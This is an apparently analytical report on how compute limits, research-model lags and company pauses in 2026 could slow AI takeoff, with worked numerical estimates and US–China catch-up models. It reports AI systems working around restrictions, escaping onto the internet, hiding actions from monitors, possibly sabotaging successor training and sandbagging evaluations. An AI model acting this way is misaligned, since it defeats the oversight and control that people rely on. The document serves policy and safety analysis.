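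The lag may do more to prevent sabotage than to slow AI progress. Suppose a model becomes able to interfere with its successor's training undetected at F = 0.5. At full speed, such a model exists in month 15.1 and can start work on its successor immediately. Under the nine-month lag, it exists in month 19.6 and can't be used for AI research until month 28.6, which is 13.5 months later than without the lag and three months after the takeoff period ends. No model above F = 0.36 would take part in AI research during the takeoff period. If a model could already interfere undetected at F = 0.25, the lag would delay its use in AI research from month 11.0 to month 22.6, which is still within the takeoff period.

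Nobody knows where on the index that ability lies. The rule also blocks only one route. A new model barred from AI research can still write product code or answer employees' questions, and if it can break out of its workspace, it can reach the training systems from there. Preventing that requires narrower permissions. A model that wanted to keep its goals could also behave well during its own training without access to anyone's research.

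Another advantage of a lag, according to the AI Futures Project, is that companies would probably release models to the public before using them for AI research, the reverse of present practice. Outsiders, who brought several of this year's incidents to light, would then have months to examine a model before the company used it to help build the next one. However, a company could still choose not to release the model, and a release exposes the public to any flaws in it.

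In Gan's scenario, the 21-month lag by itself lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 6.8 percentage points from the assumed 75 percent. The reduction is small because the extra months come late, when the models in use are most dangerous, and because the lag moves no chips into safety research. If safety research produced nothing, the same lag would raise the probability by 16.8 points. These results depend on the assumption that half the danger at full speed comes from using capable models and half from advancing to stronger ones.

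### Telling AI research from other work

To enforce a lag, an auditor has to decide what counts as AI research and then check which model the researchers use for it. The first step can be hard because much AI research is ordinary software engineering, and the same assistant may repair a billing page and a training script on the same day.

The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors review and classify what a model has been doing, and expects this to work after some trial and error. The auditors would need roughly the access an employee has, as METR had at Anthropic. AI systems could do some of this review. A company might trust them with its secrets more readily than it would trust people, because it can shut an AI auditor down and wipe its memory afterwards.

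Exemptions are harder. The group would like to let new models help with testing, safety research and monitoring. Without the last exemption, old models would have to monitor new ones, and at the end of the lagged path a model at 0.36 would be monitoring one at 1. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so it would have a strong case for a monitoring exemption. But the group believes most research mixes safety with capability, so a company could pass off much of its ordinary research as safety work. The group would drop exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests reserving a share of compute for safety research that the company must publish, and banning AI-assisted safety research on the rest.

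IFP proposes a less restrictive approach. Regulators would name in advance the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks, with a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips from that activity to customer services or safety work. Auditors would have fewer activities to police, but the approach gains no time until someone has set the thresholds and noticed that a company has crossed one.

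Any version of the lag must also define when a model finished training. Otherwise a developer could keep updating an old model with the new one's output while still counting it as nine months old. Outside firms could also help a developer get around the lag by using the newest public model to generate training data and selling it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project anticipates this problem for its compute floors and would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data, and a lag would need the same ban.

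### What companies paused in 2026

No company has adopted a research-model lag, but OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some internal work in 2026. Most of the suspended work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Length not stated; ended several weeks before 20 July |
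| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, reported on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | At least 18 to 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, 20 September to 1 October |

The first of these comes closest to un-deploying a suspect model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the model after the model repeatedly worked around its restrictions. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that assesses a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When they replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,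 and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. The company restored limited access based on these results.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to agents in one of its own tests. Restrictions on the models that employees use thus did not cover a second kind of internal use, in tests and research runs. The company responded by stopping research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause in RL training happened during the same period. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, then unreleased, were still on hold until they met stricter security rules. *Path to Astra*, published the following month, reports that OpenAI restarted the largest run on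 28 August.

Anthropic reported its pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and said there that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, ending the September pause that followed an agent's escape onto the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. Training now runs without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not make the restart public until 23 October.

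A pause gains little if the company resumes before it has fixed the problem, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it has. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

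### Why a two-week pause does not delay the frontier by two weeks

These pauses stopped only particular activities, and other research continued. While OpenAI postponed its largest run, it conducted smaller ones to study how its models behaved. A company can also bring forward experiments that don't need the suspended model, or use the idle chips for something else. What researchers learn in those weeks may speed up the postponed run.

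If the company's supply of chips kept growing, even a complete halt would delay the end of takeoff by less than the length of the halt. Gan calculates the effect of a twelve-month pause at the Automated Coder. On his path, the takeoff requires a fixed 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research. A company that stops for the first year and then resumes has done 2^(t/12) − 2 units by month t. It reaches 1.83 units in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so the twelve-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. The delay is shorter than the pause because the company misses the year when it has the fewest chips and resumes with a larger stock.

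The same calculation for an eleven-day halt gives a delay of about four days at the start of the takeoff period and about nine days in month 15. OpenAI's September pause did not halt all research, so on these assumptions it would have gained less time.

A pause can also delay development by more than its own length. If everything else depends on the suspended run, the next model is late by the full pause plus the time needed to restart. OpenAI says its new security rules caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and some of the security work continued after the two-week pause ended.

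The release dates show no long interruption. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the training pause, and Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Both companies might have been faster without the pauses. An auditor would need their internal schedules from before and after the pauses to measure the difference.

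## How much time does restricting compute buy?

During the pauses of 2026, the companies kept their chips and could use them for other research. A government could instead restrict compute directly by capping how much any single training run uses, stopping a company's research compute from growing, or cutting the research compute it already has. Under the same assumptions about takeoff, the time gained by a freeze and by a deep cut can differ by several years.

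AI progress continues under all of these limits because researchers keep finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. A company under a limit also keeps the weights of its best model and can still use that model for research.

### How long a cap on training runs holds

A cap on training runs forbids any run that uses more than a set number of computing operations. Suppose regulators set the cap at one tenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model today. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a developer can train the dangerous model within the cap after 1/log₁₀(g) years.

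Estimates of g differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2 on a standard measure fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds a median of about tenfold, but individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

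| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

A regulator can gain more time by lowering the cap on compute, but this works only for chips that someone monitors. *The Closing Window* warns that as dangerous models take less compute to train, developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. Limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

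The cap also doesn't limit the number of runs. A company could use all its chips to run thousands of small experiments and copies of its AI researchers, and much of the feedback that shortens the window comes from that work. A run cap is therefore more useful as a backstop to a limit on total research compute than as a substitute for one.

### Whether less compute means fewer new algorithms

The table assumes that algorithms improve as fast under the cap as they would without it. Since researchers need chips to test their ideas, a strict cap might slow algorithmic progress too.

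Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, doubts that restricting compute would slow algorithmic innovation much. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half would have been possible under either a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s, a common AI chip. A quarter needed almost no computing operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take many chips.

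*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, attributes 88 percent of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they learned to better balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. Both changes help more at larger scale. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore result from growing compute, and that part would fade if compute stopped growing.

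The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts the ideas researchers could have discovered, while the other paper measures how much the ideas helped. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with about a hundredth of the computing power of eight H100s, so no plausible cap would have prevented them. But a company confined to small runs would have gained much less from the discovery. Other improvements work at any size. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three of them together improved even a small model as much as 3.5 times the compute would have.

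Barnett's data leave out failed experiments, large-scale validation, unpublished methods at the leading companies, and everything done after the first stage of training. The compute used for innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, he expects the median innovation in 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might then slow progress. But researchers short of compute would look for ideas that need less of it and run fewer tests. A cap probably stays effective somewhat longer than the table indicates, but no study shows how many months longer.

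### What happens when compute stops growing

A freeze lets a company keep its research compute but not add to it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of software tasks an AI can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it.

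In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so algorithms can keep improving at a constant percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue, but at an ever lower percentage rate.

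The paper applies this to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

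These dates are already outdated, because the paper assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months and METR has since measured faster growth. The proportional relation between compute growth and time-horizon growth matters more, but it assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent. Many capable AI researchers would weaken the relation further if they could get more out of each experiment. The direct evidence for the relation comes from only two families of open models, in which time horizons increased with training compute at a roughly constant rate.

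The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting tool, does include AI labour. In one exploratory run with Kokotajlo's parameters, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 by default. It arrives in 2039 if experimental and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, and in March 2031, about a year later than the default, if they stop growing at the start of 2029.

The difference arises because a freeze removes only the chips a company would have added later. That loss starts at zero and grows every year, so a freeze three years before the milestone has time to take effect, whereas a freeze one year before hardly does.

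In August 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for the Automated Coder that ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the earliest forecast is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would resemble the 2029 run and delay the Automated Coder by roughly one year instead of nine. It would still lengthen the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans), which grows from 16 months to about four years in the 2029 run.

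A freeze gains less time on Gan's path. The takeoff period there requires research that would take 31.7 months with the compute available on the first day. At full speed, the company finishes it in 18 months only because its chips multiply eightfold along the way. If research compute is frozen when the Automated Coder arrives, the takeoff period lasts the full 31.7 months, a gain of almost 14 months. Gan's model doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, so research on frozen chips gets steadily faster as the AI models improve.

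### How much a tenfold cut slows research

A deep cut in compute slows AI progress immediately. The slowdown factor N is how many times longer it then takes to get from one capability level to another.

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much one unit of compute achieves in training. Let T be the compute spent on training each month. The company's capability rests on its effective compute E, the sum of everything it has spent so far, with each month's spending weighted by the efficiency at the time. E therefore grows by T × S each month, and its growth rate is

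speed of progress = T × S / E

Software efficiency improves through research:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^b

Here b measures how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and research effort rises with research compute to the power a. (These are not the elasticities a and b in the earlier condition for self-sustaining growth.) If compute stays constant, E eventually grows at the same rate as S, because only better software can then speed up training.

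Now compare two companies at the same capability E, one of which has k times less compute for everything. Let S be the efficiency of the company with full compute and S′ that of the smaller one. The smaller company progresses N times more slowly. The speed formula gives

N = k × S / S′, so S′ / S = k / N

In other words, the smaller company has reached the same capability with fewer chips, so it must be using better software. The research formula gives a second expression for N:

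N = k^a × (S′ / S)^b

The factor k^a is the loss of research effort. The other factor arises because the smaller company has already found the easier improvements and has to look for harder ones. Replacing S′ / S by k / N and solving for N yields

**N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))**

If software improvements never get harder to find (b = 0), cutting compute by a factor of k slows progress only by reducing research effort, which slows it by a factor of k^a. If they get harder to find extremely fast, software contributes little to progress, and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress tenfold.

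In simulations with the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in compute slows AI development by a factor of about 6 in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the factor is about 5. The spread comes mainly from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The estimate also rests partly on expert judgment, because another important input, how much research depends on experimental compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the model treats all of AI development as one continuous training run, while a real company sometimes has to start again from scratch.

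Gan's assumptions give a smaller slowdown. On his path, research speed rises with the square root of compute (a = 0.5) and ideas do not get harder to find (b = 0), so a tenfold cut slows research by a factor of √10, or 3.2. Keeping a = 0.5 but raising b to 1.25 gives a factor of 6.0. The smaller company then needs software 1.67 times as efficient to reach the same capability, which makes its next improvement 1.9 times as hard to find, and 3.2 × 1.9 is about 6. Most of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from different assumptions about whether ideas get harder to find during takeoff. Help from AI researchers does not explain the gap, since both companies have equally capable models at the point of comparison.

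The factor of six compares a company whose compute is cut tenfold and then frozen with one whose compute is frozen without a cut. In the 18-month takeoff, compute keeps doubling, so multiplying 18 months by six doesn't show that a tenfold cut gains seven and a half years. The next table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how much difference this makes. Each restriction starts at the Automated Coder.

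| Restriction | Takeoff period ends in month | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | – |
| Research compute frozen | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Research compute cut tenfold, then growing as before | 33.1 | 15.1 |
| Research compute cut tenfold, then frozen | 100.1 | 82.1 |

The slowdown factor of 3.2 is the last row divided by the second. If the factor were 6, the last row would be about 190 months. If compute kept growing and research were six times as slow at every capability level, the takeoff period would end in month 43. A tenfold cut in compute can therefore gain from just over one year to more than ten years, depending mainly on whether the company may keep adding chips.

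### Compute floors, worked through

The AI Futures Project's best-known proposal would cut research compute without freezing it, by setting compute floors that reserve a minimum share of a company's compute for a given use. In the group's example, at least 70 percent must serve outside customers and at least 25 percent must go to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

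Gan assumes that a company at full speed puts 50 percent into capability research, so the floors are a tenfold cut. Research capacity is then lower by √10 = 3.16 at every date. Under the floors, the company has done (2^(t/12) − 1) / 3.16 units of research by month t, and it reaches the 1.83 units that the takeoff requires when

t = 12 × log₂(1 + 3.16 × 1.83) = 33.1 months

The floors gain about 15 months, and on these assumptions they cannot gain more than 20, however long the takeoff period. If compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a company under the floors always has the research compute it would have had 20 months earlier at full speed. The gain is 18 months with a 36-month takeoff period, and also in the 30-month version, where better models bring no further speed-up. The gain is therefore less sensitive to the speed of takeoff than most other figures in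 months, but very sensitive to the growth of compute. If compute doubled only once a year, the upper limit would be 40 months.

Safety research will probably also help a company make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly. The effective share for capabilities is then 10 percent, the takeoff period ends in month 28.2, and the gain shrinks to ten months. Gan uses a share of 7.7 percent in his example because it delays the end of the takeoff period by exactly twelve months.

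The time gained also depends on how much compute goes to capability research before the restriction. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Requiring at least 70 percent to go to customers would therefore more than double their share. If all of the 73 percent were capability research, cutting it to 5 percent would extend the takeoff period to 36 months. The actual period would be shorter, because some of that spending pays for safety work and other internal uses.

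The floors gain time only by taking compute away from capability research. Moving chips from customers to safety research could make models safer, but it would not delay any capability. Gan calculates that if safety research produced nothing, the floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living with risky models. Across ten assumptions about how safety research works, however, the floors reduce that probability by between 15 and 71 points.

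A company could recover the lost time by buying more chips. Because the floors are shares of total compute, each doubling of that total beyond what the company had planned would offset six months of growth. Regulators could prevent this by limiting the absolute amount of research compute, which comes closer to the last row of the table above.

Lifting the rule early would also cancel much of the gain. If the government drops the floors after two years, the company is at F = 0.27 and can return half of a much larger stock of chips to research. It then covers the rest of the index in 3.4 months, compared with 6.5 months from the same level without the rule. The takeoff period still ends more than nine months later than it would have with no intervention, but its most dangerous part is shorter.

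### Enforcing a limit within one country

A government with no plan in place could start by ordering AI companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Compliance is comparatively easy to check, since any chip that does not serve a customer has to stand idle. Companies might generate large amounts of training data before the order takes effect, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, but they could not train a new frontier model.

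It is less certain whether customers could use so much compute at short notice. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has exceeded its capacity in the past. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. If some chips could not be switched to customers, the company would lose money, but the delay would not be shorter.

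Floors require more supervision than a full stop because research continues alongside the permitted uses. The AI Futures Project would assign this supervision to the same kind of auditors it would use for the research-model lag. They would check that work recorded as customer service is really done for outsiders, and that the company does not train its models on records of that service. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient. Serving customers and training models also look different from the outside, and Gan cites research suggesting that data centre operators can tell them apart.

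Safety research is harder to recognise. The AI Futures Project would require the company to publish the results and nearly all the code, so that nobody has to judge each project. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might leave its most advanced methods out of its safety experiments, making them less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough that misusing all of it would do little damage, and letting the company keep some secrets. Regulators could raise the floor to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

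Regulators would also have to adjust the shares as they saw how fast capabilities were rising. A company might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance. These checks assume the company is the only opponent. Two governments checking each other would need more robust, hardware-based methods.

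All of this takes time to set up, and AI progress continues in the meantime. The table below shows how much time is gained on Gan's 18-month path when a cut from 50 to 5 percent starts late.

| Month in which the floors start | Capability F at that point | Takeoff period ends in month | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.1 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 30.7 | 12.7 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 26.5 | 8.5 |
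| 15 | 0.49 | 23.1 | 5.1 |

Taking six months to set up the floors shortens the delay they buy by only slightly more than two months, because the company has relatively few chips and weaker AI researchers at that stage. Taking another six months shortens it by four more. An immediate stop could cover the set-up period. If the company served only customers for the first six months and the floors began after that, the takeoff period would end in month 34.2, slightly later than with floors from the first day.

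Much of the set-up can be done before limits are needed. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing the auditors in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and running a trial with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent. Creating an agency that can compel audits may require an act of Congress, which would be hard to obtain during a takeoff that lasts only months. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile today, but they agree that limits should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone and be practised before then.

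### Waiting for a threshold

IFP would wait for firmer evidence of danger before restricting compute. It argues that slowing AI down would delay medical treatments, technologies and economic growth. In August 2026 it considered rapid automation of AI research well supported, but found much weaker evidence on how far this would speed up AI progress and how dangerous that would be. If the danger never materialised, restrictions would have done a lot of harm for no benefit.

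The restriction would apply only if a company crossed a threshold set in advance. People who expect explosive progress get a commitment to act, and people who don't expect it give up little, because they think no company will ever cross it. IFP hopes this would let the two groups compromise. Progress could still be much faster than today even after a company had moved compute from the riskiest research to customers or safety work. IFP also fears that a government with no plan would react to the first serious accident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

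For now it supports policies that focus on serious and irreversible harm, let existing AI keep spreading through the economy, and are useful even if the danger is small. They should also not put careful companies at a disadvantage or create powers that a government could easily abuse. Compute floors in force today would fit poorly with the focus on serious and irreversible harm, while trials of the auditing would fit all of these aims.

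Waiting gains less time if people are slow to notice that a company has crossed the threshold. If outsiders needed thirteen months to confirm the Automated Coder, as they did to learn of the acceleration at Anthropic, floors that started in month 13 would gain seven and a half months on Gan's path instead of fifteen. A threshold well below the Automated Coder would allow for such a delay but increase the risk of acting on a false alarm.

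Better information would shorten the delay without lowering the threshold. IFP wants companies to publish data on how much of their research they have automated, and Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. Around month 12 of Gan's path, the takeoff period would lengthen by about one month for every month earlier that such reporting allowed the floors to start.

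## How long can one company or country slow down before a rival catches up?

A company policy or a national law slows only the developers it covers. If a rival with weaker safeguards reaches dangerous capabilities first, the leader's slowdown gives nobody more time to respond. The calculations so far assume a single developer with no competitors, so a rival may make some of the months gained unusable.

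Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, distinguishes two ways for a developer to slow down alone. It can burn its lead by spending the months it is ahead on safety work while staying in front. This slowdown can last only as long as the lead, which Carlsmith warns may be short when everyone is racing. The developer can instead drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, for example because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself. It can stay out indefinitely, but the remaining racers still create the danger.

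### How many months companies and countries have

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts responses to misalignment by how much political support they need. According to an abstract of the work, the US government secures one to three years in Plan B, while in Plan C a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety work. Plan D assumes so little support that a small team inside the company has to reduce the risk with limited compute. These periods are planning assumptions for different political conditions, not measurements of any company's actual lead.

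Recent events suggest that the upper end of Plan C would be unusual. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also held back its model Mythos from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The post also points out that outsiders cannot check the six-week delay, since both the old date and the new one come from Anthropic.

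A law that covered every US company would let them all slow down without falling behind one another. Anthropic now waits only 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The limit on slowing down would then be the US lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

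In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for improving capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). That much extra time is longer than most of the range he gives for the US lead.

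The AI Futures Project estimates that China is roughly where the US was four to eight months ago in AI development. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, and concludes that slowing down alone can gain "at most a year or so".

| Source | What the figure describes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan C | Lead that a company spends on safety | 2–9 months |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | Time that the US government secures | 1–3 years |
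| Amodei | Extra time that could greatly reduce the risk | 1–2 years |
| Amodei, via Freedom Bunker | Usual upper range of the US lead over China | 6–12 months |
| AI Futures Project | US raw lead over China | 4–8 months |
| AI Futures Project | Catch-up time if the US halted | about 12 months |

All of these are expert judgments. People also disagree about how much a year of slowdown would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". A year could still reduce the risk considerably.

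### Why catch-up takes longer than the raw lead

If a leader stops, a follower six months behind may need more than six months to catch up. Part of the follower's speed comes from diffusion, the progress it gains from the leader through published methods, imitation and theft. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, so its progress may slow.

Gan derives the catch-up time from this idea. Let G be the capability gap when the leader stops, and r the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. Diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. At the moment of the halt, the follower therefore advances by r + d × G a month. If it was keeping pace with the leader until then, its raw lag is the time it needs to cross the gap at that speed:

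raw lead = G / (r + d × G)

After the halt, r stays the same but diffusion shrinks with the gap. Let u = d × G / r, which is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the start. After t months, the share of the original gap that remains is

(1 + 1/u) × e^(−d × t) − 1/u

This reaches zero when e^(d × t) = 1 + u, so the catch-up time T is

**T = ln(1 + u) / d**

Dividing T by the raw lead removes G and d and leaves a ratio that depends only on u:

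T / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When the follower copies almost nothing from the leader, the leader can stop for about as long as its raw lead. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer the leader can stop relative to that lead.

A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time both lie within the AI Futures Project's estimates. The catch-up time is twice the lead, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion accounts for 3.9 / 4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the halt, and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. After six months, 31 percent of the original gap is left, but the follower needs another six months to close it. With its own research alone, the follower would have needed about two and a half years to close the whole gap.

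The 80 percent figure is inferred from the two time estimates rather than measured. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, the same calculation would give 94 percent for a raw lead of four months and 58 percent for a lead of eight months. Gan's fuller model, in which research accelerates as AI improves, gives 81 percent for the six-month lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an independent estimate by IFP that leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, IFP calculates that this should put the US about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the US stopped and Chinese companies otherwise continued on IFP's path, they would reach the US level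 within about 13 months without distillation, and sooner with it. A year is therefore near the upper end of the catch-up times IFP's figures imply.

The compute gap also suggests that Gan's main scenario understates how fast the follower does its own research. In that scenario, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed at equal capability, but Gan's square-root relation would give 25 percent for a follower with a sixteenth of the compute. Gan also tests a follower whose research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed. It is still six months behind, but catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12.

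A leader that paused for the full 12 months at the Automated Coder would delay the end of Gan's takeoff period by only about five months.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can slow down for longer than it can stop. Once the follower catches up, it can no longer gain from the diffusion of the leader's advances and must rely on its own research. In Gan's model, the leader therefore never falls behind if it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research at the same capability. If the leader progresses more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader completes the takeoff period first.

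In Gan's main scenario, the leader needs to spend about 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 0.85 percent, the takeoff period lasts 47 months and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

These figures depend heavily on the compute gap. If the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and devotes half of it to research, the leader has to use 50 / 16, or about 3 percent, of its own compute to match it. The compute floors described earlier leave 5 percent for capability research, which is just enough. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader would need all 5 percent.

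Even a slowdown that keeps the leader in front uses up time the leader might need later. In the full-speed scenario, the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, so if a danger sign appeared late in takeoff, the leader could still stop for almost ten months before a rival caught up. Under the compute floors, the minimum is 4.5 months.

### How one country's restraint can raise global risk

A country that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own AI systems, but a rival's systems could still cause a catastrophe. Gan estimates the probability of a catastrophe from either side's systems when the leader adopts various measures and the follower races. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The table shows the 21-month version of the research-model lag.

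| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe probability | Part from the follower | Lowest catch-up time, months | Global probability if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 9.9 | 99% |
| 12-month halt with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 0 | 94% |
| Compute floors | 41% | 31 points | 4.5 | 86% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 36 points | 3.9 | 97% |
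| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 1.5 | 99% |

A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger at or below a set level. If we ignore the follower, the ceiling reduces the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag reduces it to 68 percent. If the follower races, both measures raise the global probability of catastrophe above 80 percent, the level in an unrestricted race.

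The ceiling, like the lag, adds most of its delay near the end of takeoff. The leader therefore spends longer in the upper half of the capability range, where the follower can catch up. Two highly capable programmes are then dangerous at the same time, and one of them has done much less safety research.

Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, so more of the extra months come while both countries' models are weaker. They also raise the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, which accounts for much of their advantage. With the safety share kept at 5 percent, the best overall constant research share Gan finds gives a global probability of 57 percent, compared with 41 percent under the floors.

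The increase in global risk depends on what happens when the leader reaches top-expert-dominating AI. The main calculation assumes this also ends the danger from the follower, perhaps because the leader can defend against the follower's systems. Slowing down then raises global risk partly by delaying that protection. The last column drops this assumption and lets the follower's takeoff run to completion. In that column, global risk is slightly lower with the lag than with the race and about the same with the ceiling, but it is at least 86 percent under every option. Gan's result is therefore a reason to examine one-sided rules closely, but not evidence that they generally backfire.

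### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that the US must not lose the AI race to China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Supporters of a slowdown share part of this concern. Amodei accepts that the US and its allies must not slow down by more than their lead over China, or China could pull ahead. Carlsmith worries about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian governments.

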